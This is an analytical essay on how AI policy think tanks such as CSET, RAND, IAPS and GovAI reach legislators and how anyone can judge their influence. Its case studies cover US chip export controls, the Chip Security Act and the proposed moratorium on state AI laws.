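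Researchers also hold formal advisory roles. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. He was one of the Cambridge researchers who commented on the Commission's proposal five years earlier, in Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues' *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (2021). Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch co-chairs a separate advisory forum with a business representative.

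Businesses began asking the Commission to delay the Act before the code was finished. The Commission refused in July 2025, but a later EU regulation postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as machinery will apply from August 2028, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates. The delay therefore mostly affects people facing automated decisions about jobs or benefits, and also postpones the fundamental rights assessments that AlgorithmWatch and its allies had won.

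## How does research reach legislators and officials?

The EU let outside experts write its code of practice, which is unusual. Most researchers have to persuade an official to use their work, and they have about ten ways to reach one.

| Channel | Who usually makes the first move | What the official gets | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Either side | Findings and answers to questions | Very little |
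| Testimony | A committee | A written statement and answers | Nearly everything |
| Response to a request for information | An agency | Written recommendations | Usually the full text |
| Draft legislative text | Either side | Wording for a bill or amendment | The bill, but seldom who wrote it |
| Closed workshop | The institute | A frank discussion | Sometimes a report afterwards |
| Data tool | The institute | Figures to look up | The tool, but not who uses it |
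| Press coverage | The institute or a reporter | A finding in a few paragraphs | Everything |
| Secondment | The institute and the agency | A researcher's time | Sometimes the posting, seldom the work |
| Training course | The institute | Background knowledge and contacts | The program, but seldom who attended |
| Former researcher in office | The new employer | Expertise and contacts | The appointment |

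Outsiders can judge a private briefing only by what the participants reveal. CSET reports that its biotechnology team briefed congressional staff, security agencies and a national commission in 2025, "directly informing executive branch policy", but it does not name the policy, so nobody else can check the claim. It may still be true, since officials have little reason to publicly credit a good idea they picked up in a meeting.

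Closed workshops often follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. In September 2025 GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group gathered 10 to 15 experts under this rule to discuss topics including whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China on AI. Participants can admit doubts that they would not voice in public, but readers of any later report cannot tell whether an opinion came from an academic or a company with a commercial interest.

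Testimony is much easier to examine. All three witnesses at *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (2026), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, came from think tanks: Brookings, the America First Policy Institute and the Silverado Policy Accelerator. An invitation shows that someone on the committee wanted an argument on the record, but it doesn't show that the argument changed anyone's mind.

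The written statement can be short. Matt Pottinger, who chairs FDD's China program and was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee a five-page statement, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026). He argued against three "myths", including the idea that China could become "addicted" to American chips, and asked Congress to reverse the H200 decision and press allies to tighten their own controls. He quoted Wei Shaojun, a Chinese semiconductor official, who said the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better".

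Three months later, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) used the same quotation in almost the same English words, citing a Chinese newspaper. Committee staff may have gotten the quotation from Pottinger or found it themselves, so counting citations can miss influence as well as exaggerate it.

Officials sometimes credit a data tool. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the select committee, opposed the H200 sales in a December letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He wrote that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, citing the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's figure covered large clusters of AI chips, so the letter applied it a little too broadly.

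The origin of a bill's wording is usually harder to find. ControlAI is publicly known to have written Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, but many groups prefer to let a legislator take the credit. Comparing texts can reveal copying. In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found that more than 10,000 bills introduced in American states over eight years were almost entirely copied from model legislation. More than 2,100 of them became law. Companies and interest groups had written much of the model legislation, so the finding is stronger evidence of legislators' willingness to copy than of think tanks' influence.

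Some institutes also have a sister organization that can campaign for particular bills. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) supports several, including one to punish Chinese companies for distilling American models. A coalition letter contains less evidence than a research report, but it shows members of Congress which groups will approve of a vote.

### What does a written comment contain?

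A request for information is a government's public call for written comments before it makes policy. In early 2025 the White House science office issued one for its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 responses. One was IAPS's 14-page *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025).

The comment says that IAPS shares the president's view of AI as an opportunity for America. It then sets three goals: making American AI trustworthy, keeping advanced computing from adversaries, and preparing for new capabilities. Under each goal it tells particular agencies what to do, for example:

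- NIST should write standards for protecting model weights, equivalent to the top two levels of RAND's scale, and commission a feasibility study of location checks based on reply times.
- BIS should restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, try out a central registry of AI chips and use fines to reward whistleblowers.
- The director of national intelligence should map smuggling networks and share the results with BIS.
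- The White House should set up a council that can quickly bring experts together when a new AI threat appears.

An official could paste most of the IAPS text into a plan, and IAPS invites this by letting the government reuse it "without attribution". That is practical but makes IAPS's influence harder to trace. IAPS was also careful about the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created. It asked for a testing center inside NIST and said the government could get one by restructuring, moving or replacing the existing institute, so the new administration could accept the idea without defending its predecessor's version.

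The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, a month after IAPS asked it to, but others had asked too. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review* says the ban "closely followed" the committee's own report on DeepSeek, but Nvidia disclosed the restriction on April 15, a day before that report came out. The administration reversed the ban in July.

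It is similarly hard to tell how much think tanks influenced the finished Action Plan. The plan proposed a center for sharing information about threats to AI, and IAPS had suggested a pilot program of that kind. Owen Daniels of CSET told the BBC that parts of the plan matched recommendations his colleagues had made. But the government had received more than 10,000 comments, so nearly any plan would have matched some of them.

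### How CSET's procurement study reached Congress

The *Wall Street Journal* first reported CSET's study of the companies and universities that sell AI to China's military, as an exclusive in September 2025. An exclusive gives one newspaper an early look at a study, usually in the hope of a longer and more prominent article. Defense One (2025) also covered the study and described how a fishing boat's crew could use one supplier's drones to find other ships at night, an example that a busy official will remember more easily than a table of contract notices.

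In October, CSET held a conference based partly on the study, with Moolenaar as the main speaker. CSET's annual report says the study also "informed congressional oversight efforts" on chip exports to China, but doesn't say which ones.

The clearest evidence comes from Senate Democrats. CSET's *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips* (2025), an op-ed by Bresnick and McFaul, appeared in *The Hill* on December 3. That same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to the commerce secretary to oppose H200 sales, in a letter that does not mention CSET (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Nine days later, they and five other Democrats sent a second letter, which cites the op-ed as one of two sources for its statement that China wants the H200 partly for military and cyber operations (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In it, the senators asked the secretary 12 questions,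 including how he would keep the chips from companies linked to China's military.

Seven senators used CSET's work in an official letter. However, the op-ed was about the Chinese military's use of American chips, while the September study was about the military's suppliers. Warren and Kim had also opposed the sales before they cited CSET's work.

Moolenaar's own documents contain less evidence of CSET's influence. He was already warning in July 2025, two months before the study, that selling the H20 could help China's military. In a January 2026 letter on that subject (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), he relied on Chinese procurement records that he took from a report by the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington think tank. The 72 endnotes in his committee's April report cite Jamestown, the Institute for Progress and the German institute MERICS, but not CSET. He may have learned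 something from CSET at the conference or in a briefing, but the documents do not show it.

CSET's researchers tried again that month, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee was about to consider a package of export-control bills. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick described hundreds of Chinese military requests for American AI hardware, including one from a laboratory that wanted 16 of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips. They declined to analyze any particular bill and said they could not tell from the records how many American chips the military uses. They still concluded that the risk of failing to act outweighed the cost of tighter controls to industry.

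The committee approved a set of bills on April 22 with support from both parties, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). Members had already written and sponsored the bills before the article appeared, so the article probably did more to improve supporters' arguments than to win them votes.

### Whom do legislators and their staff listen to?

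Field experiments are better than citations at distinguishing influence from coincidence, although the best-known ones are not about AI. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. The result is encouraging, but reminder letters are cheap and face little opposition, unlike most AI regulation.

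An American experiment came closer to what think tanks do. Max Crowley and colleagues connected child and family policy researchers with randomly chosen congressional offices. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021) reports that these offices later valued research more than other offices did and used it more in the bills they introduced.

Getting a meeting is a separate problem. For a 2016 paper, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group described the attendees as constituents, 2.4 percent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff. When it described them as donors, 12.5 percent did. A 501(c)(3) think tank competes with donors for officials' time but cannot give to campaigns itself.

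Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang reported in *Science* in 2025 that documents from Democratic-controlled congressional committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those from Republican-controlled ones. The two parties also mostly cited different papers.

The letters about chip exports suggest that format also matters. Both Senate letters rely mainly on news articles and government statements. The think-tank work they cite consists of op-eds and, in one case, a post on X by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. An op-ed takes about five minutes to read, which suits staff who may have only a day to write a letter.

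Legislators are more likely to cite a long report when it contains a number that nobody else has. Warren and Hawley cited an early CNAS report on chip smuggling in their letter about export controls, and a letter from the office of Rep. Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, quotes CNAS's estimate of how many chips smugglers had moved. The April report from Moolenaar's staff at the House Select Committee on the CCP used an Institute for Progress estimate that the United States and its partners could produce 170 to 180 times China's output of advanced chips, after adjusting for quality and defects.

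### Lending and training people

An institute can also lend a researcher to a government body or international organization for a time, an arrangement called a secondment. GovAI has sent staff to Britain's technology department and two people to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where they helped the unit that studies possible futures. The host gets expertise it may not be able to hire, and the researcher learns what officials need. The work usually appears under the host's name, so readers cannot tell what the researcher contributed.

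GovAI also runs a 12-week part-time course on AI policy. Sixteen people finished it in 2025, and 90 percent of those who answered a survey said they would strongly recommend it. This shows they enjoyed it, but not that they made better decisions afterwards. GovAI planned a version for fall 2026 aimed at congressional and executive-branch staff as well as think-tank researchers.

Former researchers who work in government already know the research. Jade Leung, who helped lead GovAI when it was at Oxford, became the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Former researchers also know whom to call, though they may know the weaknesses of their old colleagues' work especially well. Officials also join research organizations. Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, was the main speaker at a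 CSET symposium in April 2025 and joined the center's new advisory board that October.

### Advising the companies

Governments later turn some of AI companies' decisions into rules. For example, once several companies have safety frameworks, a legislature can make them mandatory. The EU's code requires them of its signatories, and the FRONTIER Act would require them of large developers. An institute that improves a company's framework may therefore shape a later law without speaking to a legislator.

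GovAI advised companies on their frameworks in 2025 and also helped policymakers understand these documents. It expected much of its 2026 risk management research to cover how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. GovAI may therefore end up advising companies on how to follow the EU code, which one of its directors, Markus Anderljung, helped write.

GovAI has no obvious financial reason to be lenient with the companies, because the main funders it names for 2025 are philanthropic. But advising companies could still discourage criticism. Companies share confidential information with advisers they trust, and an adviser who publicly calls for much stricter rules may lose that access. An adviser who has helped improve a framework may also find it awkward to tell a regulator that the framework is inadequate.

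Banning advisers from working with both companies and regulators would leave regulators relying on people who have never seen how a frontier company tests its models. A more sensible approach would be to have institutes publish which companies they advise and on what, and to keep anyone who has advised a company from helping a regulator judge it. GovAI describes its advice to companies only in general terms, without naming the companies.

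## Did research change particular policies, and how can anyone tell?

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to guard against smuggling. IAPS (2025) had already told its supporters that the bill incorporated its research on location verification. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, credits President Trump's AI Action Plan, technical help from the administration and feedback from industry, but mentions no think tank.

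Both accounts may be true. A Republican congressman gains more by crediting the president than by crediting an institute few voters know, while IAPS has to show donors that their money achieved something. The CAIS Action Fund and the Foundation for American Innovation also backed the bill, so if it becomes law, several organizations can claim credit. The same difficulty in assigning credit arose with the EU's rules on general-purpose models and with Britain's AI Security Institute.

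### Ways of testing a claim

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by checking the evidence for each step between cause and effect. If a report changed a bill, at least one of the bill's drafters should have known about the report, and the draft should have changed afterwards. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence by how much it can prove.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
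|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | The claim is very likely true | The claim is only a little weaker |
| Doubly decisive | The claim holds and its rivals fail | The claim fails |

An institute that published its report after the government acted cannot have caused the policy. Publishing earlier is therefore a hoop test, a condition that is necessary for influence but doesn't prove it, since hundreds of other people may also have published before the government acted. An email in which a drafter pastes a paragraph from the report would be a smoking gun, but most influence leaves no such email.

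Bayes' rule expresses the same idea in numbers:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the research mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a paper shaped a bill, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that the institute briefed the committee. If such a briefing would happen 90 percent of the time when the research mattered and 60 percent of the time when it didn't, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, and the probability rises only to 27 percent. If she instead finds an unusual phrase from the paper in the bill, and that would happen 60 percent of the time when the research mattered and 10 percent of the time when it didn't, the odds rise by a factor of 6 and the probability rises to 60 percent. These figures are invented, and in practice evaluators have to guess them, but they show why a list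 of briefings is weak evidence of influence. Busy institutes hold many briefings, whether or not their research affects the bill.

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, is less demanding. The evaluator writes down how the research was supposed to affect the policy, collects evidence for each link, looks for other explanations, and then gathers more evidence where the case is weakest. This produces a reasoned case that the research helped, but it doesn't measure how much. An evaluator who likes the original explanation can also stop looking for others too early.

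Counting citations is an easier way to look for influence on policy. Overton, a commercial database, searches millions of policy documents for references to research. A citation shows that the document's writers knew of the work, but they may have cited it to support a decision already made. Overton also counts think tanks' publications as policy documents, so institutes can raise each other's totals by citing one another. The worst problem is that statutes and executive orders rarely have footnotes, so a count can miss the documents that matter most.

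Funders can see more than outsiders because they can read a grantee's internal records and ask officials for frank answers in confidence. One useful technique is the "bellwether" interview, in which an evaluator asks well-placed people about a policy area without telling them which organization or proposal is under study. If they mention the proposal themselves, it has probably spread. But the program officer who chose the grant may want it to have worked, and funders often keep unfavorable evaluations private.

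### Why good ideas wait

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why the same proposal can fail for years and then pass in weeks. He drew on 247 interviews, mostly with people in Washington who worked on health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently:

- problems, which officials notice because of a crisis, a statistic or complaints;
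- policies, the proposals that specialists circulate and revise, often for years before anyone asks for them; and
- politics, such as elections, public mood and pressure from organized interests.

A "policy window" opens when a crisis or a change of government makes action possible. Someone then has to present a proposal as a solution to the problem before the window closes. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Specialists must consider the proposal workable, and politicians must be able to accept it.

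Kingdon also warned against searching for the origin of an idea, because everyone got it from someone else. This suggests judging whether research shaped a policy's content separately from whether it helped get the policy adopted, since an institute may heavily influence a law's wording but have almost no effect on its passage.

Five questions help with both:

1. Did the idea appear in the research first?
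2. Does the policy's text match the research?
3. Did the researchers have access to the people who wrote it?
4. What else could explain the outcome?
5. Did the policy last?

### CSET and the October 2022 chip controls

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls the policy a landmark in US-China relations. The rules stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips there without a license. They also covered machines for making advanced chips and restricted what American citizens and green card holders could do for Chinese chip factories. According to Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, this last provision made firms suspend some activities immediately.

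CSET had studied the subject well beforehand. Between 2019 and 2021, its researcher Saif Khan published a series of papers on how companies make advanced chips, which countries control each stage, and where China depended on foreign suppliers. In a 2020 paper, his colleague Ben Buchanan argued that computing power was a better target for export controls than data or algorithms. In its annual report, CSET (2026) still calls its early paper on AI chips "seminal".

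The 2022 rules only partly match Khan's recommendations. He argued mainly for controls on chipmaking machines, and for chips he favored narrower restrictions on dangerous uses and users. The rules restricted machines, but they also restricted the most powerful chips for all of China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the government blocking the chips, then the tools for making them, and finally the components for making the tools. CSET had mapped this supply chain, but the government restricted chips more broadly than CSET's papers had proposed.

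The evidence that researchers had access to policymakers is unusually strong. Khan joined the National Security Council staff in 2021. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior technology posts in the White House in 2021 and 2022, and Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, led technology policy at the council. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* reports that Alan Estevez met Chhabra and Matheny over breakfast soon after he took over export controls at the Commerce Department in the spring of 2022. Several former officials told the publication that Chhabra's skill and determination were central to getting the strategy adopted. The article says that scholars often join a government but seldom see it act on their ideas so quickly.

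These witnesses have a stake in their account. Estevez later joined CSET's advisory board, and Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic, which favors export controls. Still, Estevez said that he and Chhabra "argued all the time", which someone inventing a success would probably have left out.

Other factors explain much of the outcome. In April 2018, before CSET existed, the United States imposed extremely strict export controls on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* considers that event decisive for Beijing's chip strategy. The first Trump administration then restricted Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* says the October 2022 rules were not an isolated act. Ambrose describes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security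 adviser, as an architect of the controls, and he could have pursued a tough policy with other advisers.

CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) observed that commentators had discussed the scope of the rules far more than their timing. CSET's papers don't explain the timing either, because they had been public for well over a year when the rules came out. The controls seem to have become possible when the papers' authors and readers held the right jobs at the same time, under a president and a national security adviser who agreed with them.

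The controls have partly lasted. The Commerce Department tightened them in October 2023 and again in December 2024. But The Wire China's *walling off china* (2025) describes how Nvidia's Jensen Huang later bypassed the bureaucracy and struck deals directly with President Trump. Washington now licenses the H200, a better chip than the ones it banned in 2022, while the limits on equipment remain.

The case that CSET influenced the content of the controls on Chinese technology is strong, although its people had more influence than its papers. The case that it affected the controls' adoption is moderate. Without CSET, the government would probably have tightened controls anyway, but later, and perhaps company by company.

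### RAND and the 2023 reporting duties

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and report the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

RAND had suggested something similar. Matheny, by then its president, told a Senate armed services subcommittee in April 2023 that the government could have industry report very large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The order covers all three. The match is fairly good because most proposals that spring called for licenses or a new agency, while RAND asked mainly for information.

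The threshold may have come from other researchers. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper led by GovAI's Markus Anderljung, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold a government might set. Its co-authors included staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the drafters could also have taken the number from a company or calculated it themselves, since anyone looking for a round number just above the training compute of the largest models at the time would have chosen a similar one.

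The evidence of RAND's access is about as strong as outsiders ever get. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, based on a researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. The speakers at that meeting were not addressing the public, though people may also exaggerate their importance to colleagues. Matheny and Jeff Alstott, who led RAND's work on technology and security policy, had both worked in the White House under Biden and knew the officials involved.

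An order on AI was likely by the summer, and it would probably have said something about testing even without RAND. RAND did not create the demand for an order. ChatGPT had alarmed legislators, Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked senators to license powerful models, and in July leading companies had promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about risks. Buchanan, formerly of CSET, was advising the White House on AI.

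President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. A president can issue an executive order quickly because Congress doesn't have to approve it, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

The order's threshold of 10^26 operations survives in California's 2025 law on frontier models and in the FRONTIER Act. The legislators may have copied it from the order, the papers behind it or each other. RAND has a strong case that it influenced the order's content but a weak case that it caused the order. A claim that it influenced the later laws would be hard to defend, because they had many other supporters.

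### The Chip Security Act

IAPS and CNAS can easily show that they published work on chip security before Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In January 2024, CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which proposed security features inside AI chips that could help enforce export controls. IAPS lists the same paper under its own researcher Onni Aarne, so a single paper can appear in two institutes' records. Later that year, IAPS published a paper on estimating a chip's location from reply times.

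The Chip Security Act matched the research closely at first but now matches it less closely. As introduced, the bill required advanced chips to have security mechanisms. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these might include export certificates, regular location checks through a server, and software that authenticates the chip. Transformer reported that the deadline for the requirement was 180 days after enactment. The version the House committee approved in March 2026 allows a year and also counts physical measures. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes a passage that accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a mechanism, and explains that the Commerce Department would choose among about four options.

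The bill could therefore become law without anyone using the method that IAPS studied. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly argues that the audits should instead be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because a smuggler who knows the date can move the chips. Rehman also suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, which is likely but unproven.

IAPS says it gave briefings and met policymakers in Washington, but it doesn't name the people who wrote the bill. One of its researchers, Cassia King, previously advised an office within the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to IAPS's *Compute Policy*. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, could judge the technology himself. Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could carry out the measures, while their trade association publicly called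 them "potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites *MIT Technology Review*. Foster says they never put this in writing. If his account is right, Nvidia did as much as any think tank to remove the main technical objection.

CNAS's estimate of how many chips smugglers had moved also helped define the problem by giving legislators a number to quote. But prosecutors supplied more vivid evidence. A week before the committee voted, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to China, according to Huizenga's office.

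To get the Chip Security Act through the Senate, its supporters chose the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 the act was reportedly in a package of changes to the Senate version, together with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. The report, which Jim Banks's office reproduces in *Tech* (2026), also describes significant opposition to all three from the technology industry. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

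In November Huang resigned from Nvidia for 11 days over his relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Soon afterwards, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting chip exports, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026). This is what Kingdon meant by a policy window. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted, but on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

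That same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signaled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the bills to the defense bill, and his was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, Congress had not published the final text, so the Chip Security Act was close to passing but was not law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

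The scandal may well explain Scott's change of mind in December, but it cannot explain the committee's vote in March or the Senate package in July. Banks had also sponsored the GAIN AI Act the year before. It would have restricted chip exports too, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing and Congress removed it from the defense bill. Banks told Huang at the hearing that the company had spent $5 million on the effort. The evidence of smuggling was already available when Congress considered that bill, so the change in politics probably mattered more than anything researchers published in the meantime.

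IAPS and CNAS have a strong claim to credit for the idea of checking where chips are. Their claim to credit for the bill's current content is moderate, because the method they developed is now one option among several. Their claim to credit for the bill's progress is moderate up to July and weak after that.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2024, R Street's Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period" moratorium, under which Congress would stop states from regulating AI for some years while it worked out what rules, if any, the technology needed. A year later, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium into the budget bill.

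At a Senate hearing in early May 2025, just before the House committee released its text, a senator asked Sam Altman whether he would support a ten-year "learning period" for the states, a term Thierer had used. Altman replied that he wasn't sure what that meant. An unusual phrase is better evidence of influence than a shared goal, but this one is not unique to R Street. Congress has used a "learning period" since 2004 to limit federal safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft, and Thierer knew that history.

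The text differs in an important way from Thierer's usual model, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which at first lasted only three years. A ten-year moratorium would give Congress much less reason to hurry and would last through several generations of AI models. Anyone who simply wanted to stop state regulation would prefer the longer period.

Thierer testified to an Energy and Commerce subcommittee on May 21, a week after the committee had approved the moratorium. His testimony could help members defend the provision, but it cannot be the reason the provision was in the bill. There is no public record of any earlier conversations with staff.

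Companies had wanted federal preemption for years. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws that March, and investors had complained about California's attempts to regulate frontier models. Republican legislators had their own reasons to dislike rules written by Democratic states. R Street offered them a respectable way to pursue an aim they already had, with a precedent from the Clinton years.

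The House passed the bill by a single vote. In the Senate, supporters rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill. The Institute for Law & AI had warned congressional staff about the Byrd Rule, but the Senate parliamentarian allowed the rewritten version. Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties opposed the moratorium, and a proposed five-year compromise collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

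Several research organizations had also argued against the moratorium. CSET's annual report quotes an op-ed opposing it by three CSET analysts in a list of media appearances, but makes no claim about its effect. That restraint is wise, because governors and Blackburn could block the provision in ways that an op-ed could not, and with 99 votes against it, no single opponent has much claim to have been decisive.

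President Trump's executive order of December 2025 pursued the same goal in a different way. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to identify which of those laws were burdensome, and White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. It also put some states' broadband funds at risk. The order did not create a learning period, and an executive order cannot cancel a state law.

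There is moderate evidence that R Street shaped the House provision, weak evidence that it caused the provision, and hardly any evidence that it shaped the executive order. But R Street did help make preemption a normal subject of debate in Washington, and the 2026 bills all had to address preemption. Kingdon called this slow work "softening up", and evaluators find it especially hard to credit to anyone.

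### What annual reports leave out

IAPS's review of 2025 says that its recommendations to the White House were "reflected in provisions on location verification" and research priorities in the AI Action Plan. The claim is reasonable, since the plan told agencies to explore location verification and IAPS had asked for a feasibility study. But IAPS had also asked for the restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip, which the government imposed and soon lifted, and the review does not mention that reversal.

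Nobody can work out an institute's success rate without also counting the recommendations that weren't adopted. Getting four of 40 recommendations adopted is a much better result if one in 50 proposals normally succeeds than if one in ten does. Governments also adopt some proposals because they had already planned to, and an institute could improve its record by recommending mainly those.

Claims of influence can also use verbs that don't show whether a policy changed. CSET's annual report says its work on military AI was "directly informing the Pentagon's policies", but a report also informs an official who reads it and rejects its advice.

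Harmful effects are also missing, most notably those of the chip controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that the controls led China to commit even more to its own subsidized chip industry, which might eventually overtake the current technology. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* replies that China's progress doesn't closely track the controls, because China also advanced quickly in solar cells and electric vehicles, where the United States applied none. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because China may have had different reasons for investing in each industry. If CSET deserves credit for the controls, it also bears some responsibility for their effects on China's chip industry.

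Other downsides are harder to see. A proposal can provoke opponents, as the moratorium did when Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties came out against it. Staff who spend a year on a bill that would have passed anyway could have worked on something nobody else was doing.

Institutes could fix much of this with little effort. Each January they could publish the few policy changes they plan to pursue and estimate how likely each one is. In December they could report on every item, including those that failed and those that passed without their help. Donors could then compare institutes' records, and researchers would have some reason to admit that a proposal had been a mistake.

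## How good is the research?

Policymakers can follow an institute's advice closely even when the advice is poor. AI policy research relies mostly on legal and policy analysis, expert surveys, forecasts, cost models, risk models and public records, and these have different weaknesses.

### What can go wrong with each method

Legal analysis works out what the text of a law allows or requires. GovAI, for example, has studied how the EU AI Act's labeling rules might apply to what AI agents do. Readers can check each step of the argument, but its conclusion is a prediction of what a court or an official will decide. The Senate parliamentarian allowed the rewritten moratorium on state AI laws despite the Institute for Law & AI's doubts. Policy analysis compares options, so its conclusions depend heavily on which options the authors include.

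Surveys help where data is scarce, but the results depend on who answers and how they understand the question. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) mentions a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50 percent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2007, so whether the predicted attack happened depends on what counts as a chemical weapon. In a more recent survey, some participants cited COVID-19 as proof that a known virus could start a new pandemic, although the strains that caused the last pandemic would not necessarily start another today.

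Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but often only after the decision has been made. Cost models can leave out something important. GovAI's comparison of data centers in the United States and the United Arab Emirates left out the wait for a grid connection, which may matter more than price to a developer in a hurry. Other people can also use a cost estimate for something it wasn't meant to show, as CEPS accused the Center for Data Innovation of doing with CEPS's figures on the AI Act.

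Public records contain only what somebody chose or had to publish, which limits CSET's count of Chinese military contracts and the studies of New York's hiring audits. Risk models multiply several uncertain numbers, so small errors in each can become a large error in the result.

### Who checks the work?

RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) is the latest version of rules that date from 1997. They cover engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy, and RAND applies them at the start of a project, partway through and in the final review. The most useful rule is that researchers must report their assumptions, data, limitations and sources of support. Much of the rest is too broad to settle a dispute. For instance, RAND wants research to be both "timely" and "replicable", but does not explain which matters more when a committee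 is about to vote.

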